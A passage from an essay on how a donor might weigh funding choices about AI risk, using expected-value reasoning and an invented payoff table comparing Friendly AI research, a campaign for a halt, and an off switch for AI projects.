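But the study may take a year. If Christiano is right that superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving by then, and the remaining money would be useless once it did, the plan is worth 2.7 units. That is still more than 2, and the donor should skip the study only if the chance is above about half. The 80% accuracy is harder to achieve. Open Philanthropy's long struggle to state the case for MIRI's theoretical research suggests how hard it could be.

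A good inquiry also has to test the weakest step. Kaas notes that repeated observations of one step are of limited help if the others remain uncertain. A donor who read ten more studies of how fast AI is improving would learn very little about whether Friendly AI research makes AI safer.

### Preferring steps that help under many assumptions

When investigating further would take too long, a donor can look for an option that does reasonably well whichever guess is right. MIRI's proposed off switch for dangerous AI projects is a candidate. The values below are invented.

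| Option | Friendly AI is achievable soon | Only a halt would work | AI remains a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI research | +10 | −4 | 0 |
| Campaign for an immediate halt | −2 | +10 | −1 |
| Building an off switch | +4 | +5 | +1 |

When Friendly AI or a halt is the best option, the off switch is at most half as good. But if the last two columns are equally likely, the off switch has the highest expected value when the chance that Friendly AI is achievable soon is between 20% and 45%. A donor who can say only that the chance is in that range doesn't need a better guess to choose the off switch, but one who is confident that it is 70% should fund Friendly AI research.

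Safeguards against engineered disease have a similar appeal. An off switch for AI projects is less certain to be harmless, because a government that could stop every project could also stop all but its own.
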